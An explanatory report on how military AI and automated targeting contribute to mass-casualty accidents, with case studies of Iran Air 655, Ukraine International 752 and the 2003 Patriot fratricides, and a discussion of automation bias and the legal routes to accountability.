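# Military AI and mass-casualty accidents: how they happen and who answers for them

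## How AI enters a military strike, and what it means to answer for one

Military artificial intelligence is software that armed forces use to sort intelligence, find and rank targets, guide weapons and assess the results of attacks. Some of it runs inside weapons, but much more runs on the computers of analysts and planners. Private contractors such as Palantir, an American data-analysis company, build a good part of it. In the US war with Iran that began on 28 February 2026, American forces struck more than 13,000 targets in 38 days, according to a White House count cited in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026). Senior officials cited in the same paper said the forces relied on Palantir's Maven Smart System to combine intelligence, identify priority targets and help choose weapons.

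When a system of this kind contributes to an attack that kills people by mistake, someone has to establish how the mistake went undetected and who should answer for it. The relevant cases start well before current AI. *Stop Saying "AI"* (2026) dates decision-support computers to the 1970s, and the computerised combat system aboard the US cruiser that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988 contained no machine learning. The older cases still matter because a crew had to decide how far to trust what a screen showed. The most recent large case is the bombing of a primary school in Minab, Iran, on the first day of the 2026 war. In May 2026, Klare called AI's role in it unclear.

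### One strike, step by step

The kill chain is the military term for the steps from finding a target to checking the result of the attack. The US Department of Defense's *JP 3-60* (2018), the last edition of American targeting doctrine open to the public, lists six: find, fix, track, target, engage, assess. Software can act at every step. Suppose, for example, that an air force is hunting a truck that carries a missile launcher near a port town.

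A drone films the coast road for nine hours. Detection software picks out the truck-sized shapes, and a classifier labels one of them a launcher with a score of 0.91 (find). Nobody has time to watch all the footage, so people later in the process won't know about anything the software missed. A second program combines the image with a satellite picture and an intercepted phone call to confirm the target's identity and work out its exact position (fix). A tracker then follows the truck (track). The truck goes under a road bridge, and the tracker follows the next truck that comes out, which may be a different one. Under American doctrine, staff who lose a target should fix it again, but the display shows no break in the track, so they have no reason to think they have lost it.

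Most of the deliberation happens in the fourth step, confusingly also called "target". Software ranks the launcher against three hundred other candidates, proposes a suitable aircraft and bomb, and estimates how many civilians the blast would reach. Staff check the law, the rules of engagement and the no-strike list, a register of protected places that includes schools and hospitals. An authorized officer then approves the strike. In the next step, "engage", the aircraft releases the bomb, whose own guidance may make the last corrections. In the final step, "assess", a program compares pictures from before and after, marks the launcher as destroyed and updates the target list. Klare describes Maven doing this last step, from damage reports to new target lists, in minutes. If the wrong truck came out from under the bridge, the database will list the strike as a success until somebody on the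 ground contradicts it.

Buildings usually enter the chain more slowly. Analysts nominate a site, open a file on it and add it to a list of candidates. A board then validates it against the commander's aims and the law, and the commander approves a ranked list from which planners assign aircraft and missiles. Before validation, intelligence agencies may vet the target, checking that the information behind it is accurate and current. The 2018 doctrine makes vetting optional so that the agencies can spend their time on sites with a high risk of misidentification or of shared civilian use. It adds that an agency's doubts do not restrict the commander's authority to attack. This reasoning is sensible up to a point, but it assumes that somebody already knows which sites are risky. The file on a building may be years old, whereas the concern with a moving truck is a gap of seconds in the tracking.

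### Autonomous weapons and decision-support systems

In the port-town strike, a person approved what the software proposed. Such software is called a decision-support system. It gathers data and proposes or ranks targets or actions, while a person formally decides. *Applying precautions in target verification with AI decision support systems* lists its typical tasks as proposing targets, calculating the expected harm to civilians and suggesting a course of action. An autonomous weapon system selects and attacks targets without further human action once someone has activated it. The Pentagon's definition, reproduced in DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023), also includes weapons that operators can override but that don't need their input. Autonomous weapons don't need advanced AI. The Israeli Harpy drone has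 been able to find and attack enemy radars by itself since the early 1990s, and Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026) describes it as arguably autonomous under the American definition.

Blanchard and Bruun (2025), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting*, distinguish the two kinds of system by how their errors lead to harm. An autonomous weapon that mistakes a civilian for a soldier attacks the civilian unless something stops it. If a decision-support system makes the same error, nobody dies unless a person believes the output and acts on it. The remedies therefore differ. Engineers and commanders can limit the weapon's target types, area and duration of operation beforehand, or build in a way to stop it. With decision-support software, preventing harm depends on whether users can challenge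 its output.

The same equipment can fall into either category, depending on how it is used. Blanchard and Bruun cite the American Patriot air-defence missile, which fires on the operator's decision in manual mode and by itself in "auto-fire" mode. Another example, from Just Security, is the Altius drone made by the American company Anduril. It can carry out a whole mission alone, but an operator still makes the final decision on each target, according to a 2023 interview with the company's chief executive. Whoever sets the mode or writes the operating procedure therefore decides which kind of system it is when it is used.

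Much policy still rests on this distinction. The US Department of Defense's directive *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) requires senior officials to approve many autonomous weapons before development and again before use. It applies only to weapon systems, so it excludes stand-alone software that only lists targets. Dorsey and Bo (2025), in *AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems in the Joint Targeting Cycle*, note that scholars too have given such software comparatively little attention. The boundary may also be moving. Bloomberg's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets* describes an unpublished revision of the targeting doctrine, approved in April 2026, that foresees "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions.

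### What a human approval settles

The officer who approved the bomb had in front of her an icon on a map, a score of 0.91, a proposed weapon and an estimate of civilian harm, and she had perhaps a minute to decide. Her approval settles much of the question of formal responsibility. A Pentagon official told Lyngaas, in *The Pentagon keeps promising to follow the law when using AI*, that responsibility for the lawful use of an AI tool rests with the operator and the chain of command, "not within the software itself". Blanchard and Bruun report that states agree nobody can transfer legal responsibility to a machine.

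It is harder to say who made the decision. She decided to strike the truck on her screen, but software had already classified it as a launcher, matched it to the truck seen before the bridge, and ranked it above three hundred others for her attention. Those judgments depended in turn on the people who chose the software's training data and set its thresholds. *The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain* (2026) argues that the weightiest choices are made when data is merged and intelligence is analyzed, and that once machines have displaced human judgment there, a person's presence at that stage achieves almost nothing. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough independent checking, may further reduce the approver's role to a formality. Blanchard and Bruun say that in this situation the decision-support system has in effect become an autonomous weapon.

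Commanders have always acted on reports they could not verify, and Gary Corn, a former senior Pentagon lawyer, told Lyngaas that AI, like people, is only as good as its data. But an officer can telephone the analyst who wrote a report and ask how sure he is. She can check an AI system's score only if the system was built to show its evidence and she has time to look. Time is the scarcer of the two. General Michael Kurilla, who formerly led US Central Command (CENTCOM), the headquarters for American operations in the Middle East, has described a system able to attack over a thousand targets every 24 hours. A single approver would have less than a minute and a half per target. That figure is crude, because many officers share the work and planners prepare some targets long in advance. It still shows why a signature in the log means little until one knows what the signer could have found out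 and whether she could realistically have refused.

### Accidents, and how they grow large

Here, "accident" means deaths that those who ordered the attack neither intended nor knowingly accepted. If the truck from under the bridge carried farm workers, their deaths were accidental. If the truck really was the launcher, and the commander knew a family of four lived beside it and judged the target worth their lives, their deaths were not accidental, even if he regretted them. If forty people turn out to have been sheltering in the house, the deaths he did not foresee were accidental.

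An accident can happen even when nothing has broken. The Pentagon's directive aims to reduce "failures" that lead to "unintended engagements", and Human Rights Watch (2023) points out that the directive's list of possible causes includes human error and faulty interaction between people and machines. The tracker at the bridge may have worked exactly as designed. Calling a strike an accident also doesn't imply that nobody was at fault, since people often cause accidents through recklessness. The term is awkward when a force knows its software misidentifies a certain share of targets and uses it anyway. Nobody intends any of the mistaken deaths, so each counts as an accident, but somebody chose to accept the total and can fairly be asked about that choice.

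A large toll can come about in four ways:

- One mistaken strike hits a crowded place. Iranian state media, as Lyngaas reports, put the number of children killed at the Minab school at 168 or more.
- A small error rate runs over a great many targets. If one in a hundred of 13,000 targets were wrong (an invented rate), that would make 130 mistaken strikes, most of them too small to draw much notice.
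- The same fault sits in many units at once. A recognition program that takes a grain lorry for a launcher will do so on every drone that carries it, and officers may read the agreement between drones as confirmation.
- A false warning starts or widens a war. An early-warning system reports missiles that nobody fired, and a government with minutes to decide fires its own.

Reviewing targets one at a time protects somewhat against the first two. It protects much less against a shared fault, because the reviewer's second source may contain the same error. A government facing a false warning may have no time for review.

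### The three duties

The law of war, also called international humanitarian law, covers attacks that use AI as it covers any others. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) says so explicitly in its *Frequently asked questions*. Blanchard and Bruun trace the relevant rules to a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions and to customary law. Customary law matters here because the United States never ratified the 1977 treaty. Three duties come up in nearly every case.

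Distinction requires attackers to direct force only at combatants and military objectives. Proportionality forbids attacking a military target if the expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the concrete military advantage anticipated. Software can estimate the harm, but the 2018 American doctrine rules out deciding by numbers alone. Precautions in attack require attackers to do everything feasible to verify the target and limit harm to civilians, and to call off the attack if the target turns out to be the wrong one.

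Legal responsibility for an accident mostly depends on whether the attacker took feasible precautions. An officer who honestly mistook farm workers for a missile crew did not intend to attack civilians, and lawyers will judge her by what was reasonable given the information she had or could have got. For Corn, an investigator should ask whether it was reasonable to rely on the intelligence, including the output of any AI system behind it. Much then depends on what counts as "feasible", since a commander can say that the battle allowed only a minute for checks. Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) argues that a force that deliberately shortens the time for verification cannot use the lack of time as an excuse. That seems right when the force chose the pace, but much less clear when the enemy imposed it.

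### Ways of answering for a strike

"Accountability" covers several quite different things, and a government can offer one while refusing the rest.

| Form | Who answers, and to whom | What it can produce |
|---|---|---|
| State responsibility | A state, to the injured state or an international court | Acknowledgement, apology, compensation |
| Criminal trial | An individual, to a military, civilian or international court | Conviction and prison; findings of fact |
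| Military discipline | A service member, to superiors | Reprimand, loss of rank or pay, removal from command |
| Civil damages | A government or company, to victims who sue | A money judgment; evidence that a court orders the defendant to hand over |
| Ex gratia payment | A government, to victims, by its own choice | Money, with no admission of legal liability |
| Legislative oversight | Officials, to elected members | Testimony, published reports, changes to budgets and laws |

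People tend to think first of a criminal trial, but it is the form of accountability that fits accidents worst, since most war crimes require intent or something close to it. Command responsibility makes a commander criminally liable for subordinates' crimes that he knew or should have known of and failed to prevent or punish. If the subordinate made an honest mistake, however, there is no crime for the commander to answer for. Some philosophers go further and claim that machines create a responsibility gap, in which a machine causes a wrongful death and no person can fairly be held responsible. Even if they are right, the state can still be responsible, because state responsibility requires a breach by its forces but does not require a guilty individual.

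Every form of accountability except the ex gratia payment depends on somebody finding out what happened, and the armed force that carried out the strike usually has the evidence. Democrats in Congress have pressed the Pentagon to say whether AI was partly at fault at Minab, Lyngaas reports. The Pentagon or its contractors would hold any record of what the software showed that day and who looked at it.

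## Iran Air flight 655 and the crew of the USS Vincennes

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air flight 655, a scheduled airliner crossing the Persian Gulf from Bandar Abbas to Dubai, killing all 290 people aboard. The ship carried Aegis, a combat system whose computers use long-range radar to track many aircraft at once and display them to the crew. Aegis tracked the airliner correctly from takeoff until the missiles hit, but the crew believed it was a fighter diving at them.

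Most of the detail comes from the U.S. Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988), usually called the Fogarty report after Rear Admiral William Fogarty, who led the inquiry. Fogarty was on the staff of CENTCOM, which commanded the American forces in the Gulf, and the analysts of the ship's data tapes included people from the Navy's own Aegis programme office, so neither he nor they were disinterested. But the tapes contradict the crew's account on the central facts, and sailors on a nearby frigate, the USS Sides, confirmed the airliner's climb and the type of signal it was sending.

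### Seven minutes

American warships were escorting Kuwaiti tankers through the Gulf during the Iran-Iraq War, and by 1988 they had fought Iranian forces several times. After an Iraqi jet hit the frigate USS Stark in 1987, commanders received revised rules of engagement, which stressed that they did not have to wait for an enemy to fire first. In late June 1988, Iran moved at least one F-14 fighter to Bandar Abbas, an airfield that airliners also used. Intelligence officers warned of an attack around the 4 July holiday.

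According to Fogarty, Iranian gunboats fired on the Vincennes's helicopter on the morning of the 3rd. Captain Will Rogers took his ship towards them, opened fire at 10:13 local time and entered Iranian waters during the fight. Flight 655 took off at 10:17, 27 minutes late. The table compares what Aegis recorded with what the crew said and did. Distances are in nautical miles.

| Local time | What Aegis recorded | What the crew said or did |
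|---|---|---|
| 10:17 | A new aircraft over Bandar Abbas, 47 miles off, at 900 feet, sending transponder code 6760 | Labelled it "unknown, assumed enemy", as orders required for everything coming from Iran |
| 10:20 | 6,160 feet at 34 miles, still sending only code 6760 | Announced a code that Iranian F-14s used, and tagged the aircraft as an F-14 on a large screen |
| 10:21 | 7,000 feet at 29 miles | Told the task force commander that an F-14 was closing; he agreed to an attack at 20 miles but wanted a warning first |
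| 10:22 | 9,200 feet at 22 miles | Held fire as the aircraft passed 20 miles; one operator later recalled reporting a loss of height |
| 10:23 | 11,230 feet at 16 miles, 371 knots | Reported falling height and rising speed to Rogers, who decided to fire |
| 10:24 | 12,370 feet at 12 miles, 380 knots | Rogers turned the firing key at five seconds past the minute |

The missiles hit the airliner at 13,500 feet, while it was still climbing inside its assigned air corridor. The flight had lasted about seven minutes, and Rogers had known of a possible threat for less than four minutes when he decided to fire.

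During those minutes one of the ship's guns jammed, and the crew turned the ship sharply at 30 knots to aim the other at the gunboats. Books and loose equipment fell off the desks in the combat information centre. One officer saw that the aircraft was climbing, jumped up and said "possible COMAIR", meaning a commercial aircraft. Rogers raised a hand to acknowledge him, but nobody pursued the possibility.

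The airliner did not answer nine radio warnings, five on a military distress frequency and four on the civil one. One addressed an "Iranian F-14". Fogarty thought the pilot was probably not listening to the civil distress frequency because he was busy with the climb and air traffic control, but he conceded that the wording did not make clear which aircraft the ship meant. A separate inquiry by the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the United Nations agency for air travel, was more critical of the ship. The Los Angeles Times' *Iran Assails World Body's Ruling on Airbus Downing* reports that ICAO investigators found that only one challenge clearly identified the airliner, and that the Vincennes could not hear the pilot talk to controllers. *Excerpts From Report of Icao Fact-Finding Investigation* (1989) records their finding that the airliner's crew were properly qualified,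 with no sign that they were unfit to fly.

The captain of the Sides, about 18 miles away, judged the same aircraft no threat because it would not pass close to his ship, it was emitting no fighter radar, and F-14s were poorly suited to attacking ships. Two of his men already thought it was a scheduled Iranian flight. The comparison is a little unfair to Rogers, who was in a gun battle and had the aircraft coming straight at him, but it shows that the available evidence left room to conclude that the aircraft was not a fighter.

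### How correct data became a false report

Two false reports mattered most, and they arose differently.

The report that flight 655 was an F-14 began with a code from a transponder, a radio that answers radar signals. Civil and military aircraft both use Mode III codes. Mode II codes are military, and Airbus had never delivered an airliner that could send them. The Vincennes's identification supervisor had a separate reader that picked up replies from wherever he pointed it. He pointed it at Bandar Abbas as the airliner took off and left it there for almost 90 seconds while the airliner flew on. He saw a Mode II code, 1100, and attributed it to flight 655. Atmospheric conditions were carrying signals unusually far that day, so the reader could have picked up a military aircraft parked at the airfield. The main Aegis computers, which match each reply to a particular aircraft, never held a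 Mode II code for flight 655.

The false reports about the aircraft's height are harder to explain. The tactical information coordinator, a petty officer who relayed reports about aircraft, kept calling out that this one was descending, and by the end he was yelling. The small read-out on his own console would have shown it climbing. Rogers's air-warfare adviser had the same read-out but passed the reports on without checking it. He later said that "data to me doesn't mean anything, because I reacted to people" he had worked with and thought reliable.

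Because the tapes and testimony disagreed so badly, Fogarty called in a Navy psychiatrist and a physiologist. They explained the discrepancy as "scenario fulfilment", in which a person who is sure what is happening unconsciously rejects or distorts evidence that does not fit. The coordinator was sure the aircraft was an F-14, and it was heading for the ship and not responding to warnings. On this account, he perceived a descent because he expected an attack.

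That is plausible, but it is an interpretation made afterwards, and the specialists reached Bahrain only after the hearings had ended. According to Fogarty's report, the coordinator may also have called out the range, which really was falling, and his listeners may have mistaken the numbers for altitude, or he may have read the wrong figure. Fogarty ruled out a mix-up between two aircraft carrying the same track number, although the airliner's original number had been reassigned to a friendly aircraft more than 100 miles away.

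The crew also seems to have misremembered some details. Several men recalled the plane being at about 7,800 feet around the moment of firing, and one said he could not get the number out of his mind. Flight 655 did pass through 7,800 feet, but about 33 seconds after the missiles hit, when it was falling into the sea.

The senior officers who reviewed the case disagreed about how much the false height mattered. General George Crist, the head of CENTCOM, thought the last report of a descent might have been pivotal. Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, doubted that it was decisive, because an unidentified aircraft approaching the ship could also attack from 13,000 feet. Fogarty concluded that Rogers might not have fired if he had relied only on the computer's data. Crowe has a point, because even without the F-14 report the aircraft would have stayed "assumed enemy"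 under an order that gave that label to every track out of Iran. Crist promised to have that order corrected.

### The screens, and what carries over to newer systems

Crowe wrote that Aegis had performed as designed. Press reports before publication said the same, as the title of Time's *Blaming Men Not Machines* suggests. Yet Crowe and Fogarty both wanted changes to the design. Rogers and his senior officers watched four large screens, which showed an aircraft's position, course and speed but could not show its height in real time. An officer had to find the height in columns of figures on a small console read-out. Rogers did not normally use his read-out, and his large screen was showing the gunboats.

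Fogarty recommended that the Navy consider showing altitude on the large screens and making the transponder reader follow the selected aircraft automatically. Crowe suggested displaying the word "ascending" or "descending" and finding some way to separate crucial information from the rest. These modest changes directly address both false reports. It is hard to call the mistake purely human when both reviewers proposed changing the equipment to prevent another.

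Aegis used no machine learning. It applied rules that people had written, such as one that would label certain very fast aircraft as assumed enemies. Flight 655 triggered none of the system's alert rules, and Crowe pointed out that nobody had ever claimed Aegis could recognise a type of aircraft. A modern classifier does make that kind of judgment, and it can be wrong even when every sensor is working. The remedy suggested by the Vincennes, trusting the computer over an excited crewmate, therefore does not apply to such classifiers. If the classifier were faulty, that remedy would make things worse through automation bias.

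The human side of the case, which more accurate software would not have changed, applies much better to military AI. Someone gave an early identification of the aircraft, others repeated it, and the repetition sounded like confirmation. Four men believed the aircraft was descending, but Crowe noted that it was unclear whether they had concluded this independently. The officer best placed to check was also handling the radio reports to headquarters, and a less experienced man had replaced the person who might have caught the error.

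Investigators could reconstruct most operators' button presses to the second from the tapes, but not what Rogers, his air-warfare adviser and the tactical action officer had done at their own consoles. They therefore depended on testimony for the actions of the three most important people in the room, which matters for accountability.

### No punishment, and a payment without admission

Hours after the shootdown, Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, told reporters that the aircraft had been outside the commercial corridor and flying at about 450 knots (Los Angeles Times, 1988). He also said it was diving. A later Los Angeles Times article, *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate*, compared those statements with Fogarty's findings that the airliner had been in the corridor, climbing, and flying slower than Crowe had said. To its credit, the Pentagon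 published those findings within seven weeks, even though they contradicted him.

Fogarty found no negligent or culpable conduct by anyone in the Navy. No court martial followed, and Crowe and the Secretary of Defense, Frank Carlucci, announced that nobody would face discipline, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors*. Crist had written that the air-warfare adviser's performance "leaves room for question", and had reported an administrative censure of one person, whose name the released text omits. A memo in the U.S. Department of Defense's *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988) directed him to withdraw the censure. Some of the crew later received medals, as Snopes' *Did the U.S. Navy Shoot Down an Iranian Passenger Jet in 1988* (2018) confirms. Rogers received the Legion of Merit for his period in command.

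Crowe placed the principal responsibility on Iran, which in his view had started the gunboat fight and then let an airliner take off into it. The airport tower did fail to warn the pilot. But Crowe's argument explains why the airliner was in danger and does little to explain why a ship with correct data shot at it.

Iran asked ICAO's governing Council to condemn the United States, recognise an international crime and call for compensation. The Council declined. Its resolution of March 1989, reproduced in ICAO's *Observations of the International Civil Aviation Organization* (1992), deplored an "accidental destruction" that followed errors in identification, and assigned no legal responsibility. Iran then sued at the International Court of Justice in May 1989. ICAO told the court that Iran had never used the organization's formal dispute procedure, which was the only one whose outcome a state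 could appeal to the court. This affected whether the court could hear part of the case, but the judges never ruled on the question because the two governments settled in 1996.

The United States paid $61.8 million for the families of the Iranian victims. The Black Vault, an online archive of declassified documents, describes this as an ex gratia payment, with no admission of liability and no formal apology. It gives an average of $213,103 per passenger, but this understates the amount per Iranian victim because it divides the sum by all 290 dead, including non-Iranians. The payment was part of a $131.8 million agreement, and the rest went to unrelated banking claims.

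### Koohi v. United States

Some of the families had meanwhile sued in a federal court in California. They claimed that the Navy had operated the Vincennes negligently, that companies involved in building Aegis, including General Electric and RCA, had designed it defectively, and that each fault had contributed to the misidentification. The trial court dismissed both claims, and the Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit upheld the dismissal in *Koohi v. United States* (1992). Judge Reinhardt wrote the main opinion.

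He first rejected the broadest defence, that a military decision of this kind is a political question that courts may not review. In 1900, the Supreme Court had reviewed the Navy's wartime seizure of two Spanish fishing boats and held that the Navy must return them. A claim for money also does not require judges to direct future operations. A second judge, Andrew Kleinfeld, agreed with the result but not with this part of the reasoning. He thought the court could probably leave the question open, since immunity settled the case anyway, but he would have held that the courts had no jurisdiction if he had needed to decide.

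Next came immunity. Nobody can sue the United States without its consent. Congress gave a general consent to negligence suits in the Federal Tort Claims Act, but it held back claims "arising out of the combatant activities of the military or naval forces" in time of war. This is the combatant activities exception, and two things about it were in doubt:

- Congress had not declared war on Iran. Reinhardt held that "time of war" covers an organized series of significant hostile encounters that the executive has deliberately entered. Otherwise, he noted, the Korean and Vietnam wars would not have counted.
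- The families also relied on the Public Vessels Act, which allows suits over harm done by government ships and has no such exception. The court read one into it, since the reference to naval forces in the other statute would otherwise have meant almost nothing.

Reinhardt explained why Congress would want such a rule by considering the purposes of damages. Damages make people more careful, but Congress did not want sailors in combat to hesitate for fear of lawsuits. Damages also compensate the innocent, but war harms so many innocent people that he saw little sense in singling out the victims of negligence. Finally, damages punish, and he doubted that many Americans would want to punish servicemen for acts done to protect their own lives. The government's immunity therefore did not depend on the quality of the crew's decision, and he wrote that it would have applied even if they had shot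 down the airliner deliberately.

Private companies have no sovereign immunity, so the court had to decide the claim against the makers of Aegis on other grounds. In *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988) the Supreme Court had held that federal law can displace a claim against a defence contractor if allowing it would defeat the purpose of one of the exceptions. Reinhardt reasoned that one purpose of the combatant activities exception is to ensure that nobody owes a duty of reasonable care to the people against whom authorized wartime force is directed. A judgment against the manufacturers would have created that duty. The claim therefore failed without any court examining whether the displays were defective.

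This last step is the weakest, because Reinhardt's reasons for the exception concern people making decisions under fire. An engineer choosing where to show an aircraft's altitude has months or years to decide and doesn't need to be bold. The court answered that Aegis was not there to protect "enemy forces or persons associated with those forces", but that description fits airline passengers from six countries poorly. A better argument for the result is that a manufacturer afraid of such suits might build a system that is slower to report threats, which would put sailors at risk. But that is a reason to weigh the design carefully, and the ruling meant that no court would do so.

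The Supreme Court declined to take the case in 1993, according to a later brief by the U.S. Department of Justice. Other courts have since disagreed about how far the rule protects contractors who do more than supply a weapon.

### Ukraine International flight 752

In a similar case on 8 January 2020, an Iranian Revolutionary Guard air-defence unit near Tehran fired two missiles at Ukraine International Airlines flight 752, killing all 176 people aboard. Hours earlier, Iran had launched missiles at bases in Iraq that housed American troops. Its forces were expecting retaliation, but the authorities had left the airspace open. The authorities denied the shootdown for three days before admitting it.

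In March 2021, Iran's civil aviation investigators reported that the unit had moved its launcher and failed to realign it with north, which left its bearings wrong by about 107 degrees. An airliner climbing away from Tehran's main airport therefore appeared to be approaching from the south-west. The operator could not get through to his command centre and fired without the permission he needed. If this is right, he trusted a display that was wrong because other people had been careless, whereas the men on the Vincennes misreported a display that was correct. A Canadian government team, which had no access to the physical evidence in Iran, found no sign of premeditation but considered the Iranian account seriously incomplete.

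Unlike the United States, Iran prosecuted members of its armed forces for shooting down an airliner, Ukraine International Airlines flight 752, in 2020. In April 2023 its judiciary announced that a military court had convicted ten of them. The launcher's commander was sentenced to 13 years, and the others to between one and three. An association of victims' families rejected the trial as a sham that shielded senior officials. Their complaint has some merit, since convicting the launcher's commander does not hold anyone accountable for the decision to keep airliners flying that night.

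Britain, Canada, Sweden and Ukraine sued Iran at the International Court of Justice in July 2023 over the 2020 shootdown of Ukraine International Airlines flight 752, under a 1971 treaty against attacks on civil aviation. In January 2024 they opened a second case before the ICAO Council, using the formal dispute procedure that Iran had not used in 1988. Iran objected that the Council had no jurisdiction. The Council rejected the objection in March 2025, and Iran appealed to the Court the following month. By then, more than five years after the shootdown, neither body had ruled on whether Iran was legally responsible.

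## Automated air defences that killed their own side

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, the screens of American Patriot air-defence missiles showed threats that did not exist, and the soldiers operating them had learned to believe what they saw. This was the opposite of the problem on the USS Vincennes, where the crew misread correct data. Patriot units shot down two friendly aircraft in the first two weeks of the invasion, killing three airmen. In 2007, a computerised anti-aircraft gun killed nine South African soldiers during an exercise.

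Armies call such deaths fratricide. These tolls are small, and the interesting question is what kept them small.

### How a Patriot battery classifies a track

A Patriot battery has a radar, a control station where the operators sit, and several missile launchers. When the radar picks up an object, software follows it as a "track" and compares its flight path with stored criteria. The battery also sends an identification friend or foe (IFF) signal, a coded radio signal that triggers an automatic reply from a friendly aircraft's transponder. The software then labels the track as, for example, an aircraft, a ballistic missile or an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars such as the battery's own. The operators see the label as a symbol on a screen.

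Patriot operators are supposed to add what the software lacks, such as knowledge of where friendly aircraft are flying, and decide whether the rules of engagement allow a shot. In semi-automatic mode, the battery fires only if an operator authorises it, while in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it. John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory who first worked on Patriot in the late 1970s, describes the automatic mode in *Patriot Wars* (2017) as close to all-or-nothing, with few points at which the crew can influence the software.

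The logic of Patriot's automatic mode came from Safeguard, a 1970s system for shooting down nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot operates in lower, busier airspace, where mistaken identity is much more likely. When the Army introduced it in 1984, the official guidance was to leave the automatic mode off. But in the 1991 Gulf War, Iraqi Scud missiles arrived too fast for people to handle each step, so crews switched to automatic. According to Hawley, the Army then grew complacent, kept relying on the mode, and reduced its crews' training and experience.

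Hawley had warned against this in a 1992 paper. He is not a neutral witness, since his own warning was ignored, but the Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, also found that the Army had trained operators to trust the software.

### The Tornado

In the early hours of 23 March 2003, local time, two British Tornado jets were returning to Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait. The second had just begun its descent when a Patriot battery's software classified it as an anti-radiation missile heading for the battery. The crew sent an identification friend-or-foe (IFF) signal and got no answer. They had about a minute to decide, and they fired. The missile killed the pilot and navigator instantly.

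A Royal Air Force board of inquiry, summarised in the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), listed eight contributory factors. Five of them concerned Patriot. Several ordinary safeguards had failed together:

| Safeguard | Why it did not work |
|---|---|
| Encrypted IFF | The Tornado's set had a fault, probably a power failure, and the cockpit gave no warning |
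| Simpler, unencrypted IFF | Nobody had loaded the codes into the battery's equipment |
| Classification criteria | They covered anti-radiation missiles from all over the world, not just the types Iraq was known to have, and a descending Tornado fitted them |
| The wider air picture | The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so it reached headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery |
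| The crew's judgment | Their training stressed firing early and trusting the system, not recognising false alarms |
| The aircraft's route | Planners had not taken the positions of the Patriot batteries into account |

The board thought that if the crew had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its path changed. But it was a lot to expect the crew to wait when they believed a missile was about to hit them. They had also followed their rules of engagement, which the board considered too weak to protect a friendly aircraft.

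The board described the battery as operating "autonomously", meaning only that it lacked a proper link to its headquarters. The crew launched the missile themselves.

### The F/A-18

Commanders responded to the loss of the Tornado by telling battery crews to keep their launchers on standby, so that nothing could fire until somebody had taken a second look. The batteries stayed in automatic mode. The next shootdown, on 2 April, happened under this arrangement.

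According to Hawley, radar interference produced a false track, which the software classified as a ballistic missile. The tactical director, the officer in charge at battalion headquarters, ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready," intending only to prepare. But the batteries under the headquarters were in automatic mode for ballistic missiles, so making a launcher ready amounted to permission to fire, and the first available launcher fired. There was no ballistic missile, but as the interceptor neared the expected position, it switched on its own seeker and detected a US Navy F/A-18. The pilot, Nathan White, was returning to the carrier USS Kitty Hawk, as The Register (2004) reported, and he died instantly.

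Hawley thinks the director either did not know which mode the batteries were in or forgot in the rush. The director had been put in the process to prevent another mistake, but gave the order that set off the launch. Adding a human decision doesn't help much if the human misunderstands what the decision will do.

The Defense Science Board reviewed the whole campaign and found three shortfalls. Identification friend or foe (IFF) systems had performed very badly, as they had in many earlier exercises. Air-defence systems shared far less information than people assumed. Patriot's largely automatic operation suited a heavy missile attack, but its crews faced nine Iraqi ballistic missiles among 41,000 flights by their own side. Patriot had no assigned role against aircraft in that war.

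With about 60 batteries and 41,000 flights, batteries might have seen a friendly aircraft up to 2.5 million times. If the software and crew together erred only once in a million times, they would still have shot down two or three. Patriot units engaged nine enemy missiles and two friendly aircraft, so nearly a fifth of their targets were friendly. Because enemy targets are so rare compared with friendly aircraft, a system can identify almost everything it sees correctly and still often be wrong when it fires. A test that reports only the overall error rate would not reveal this.

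### Automation bias

Hawley blames the shootdowns partly on unwarranted trust in the system, a case of automation bias. The opposite error, algorithm aversion, is rejecting a machine's advice despite good reason to take it.

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) tested how advice from an AI or a human affected the way people identified aircraft. It involved about 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants had seven or ten seconds to say whether a partly or wholly obscured aircraft belonged to their own military or an adversary's. After five practice rounds with feedback, they did ten more in which most saw a recommendation from either an "AI algorithm" or a human analyst after answering, and could change their answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the advice was correct and whether they described the adviser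 as extensively tested or still in training.

People changed their answer in 23% of the rounds with advice. How often they did so on the AI's advice depended on their knowledge and experience of AI. Those with the least background changed their answer about 20% of the time, those with a moderate background 25%, and those with the most 16%. Participants who had got every practice round right changed their answer on the AI's advice 18% of the time, compared with more than 25% for those who had got none right.

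These differences are modest, and the measure is rough. A switch counts the same whether the advice was right or wrong, so the figures measure how much people relied on the advice, not how often it misled them. They also include rounds in which the advice presumably agreed with the first answer. The AI was not always more persuasive, since people followed the human more often when the researchers described the adviser as extensively tested.

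The implications for a missile crew are less clear. Horowitz and Kahn argue that the general public is a fair stand-in because fairly junior personnel would do such a task and nothing suggests that they would do it differently. But the Army had spent years teaching Patriot operators to trust the system, which suggests that they would. Horowitz and Kahn propose testing people in national security work next. They also did not assign anyone a background in AI, so their curve cannot show that more training would make soldiers rely on AI less.

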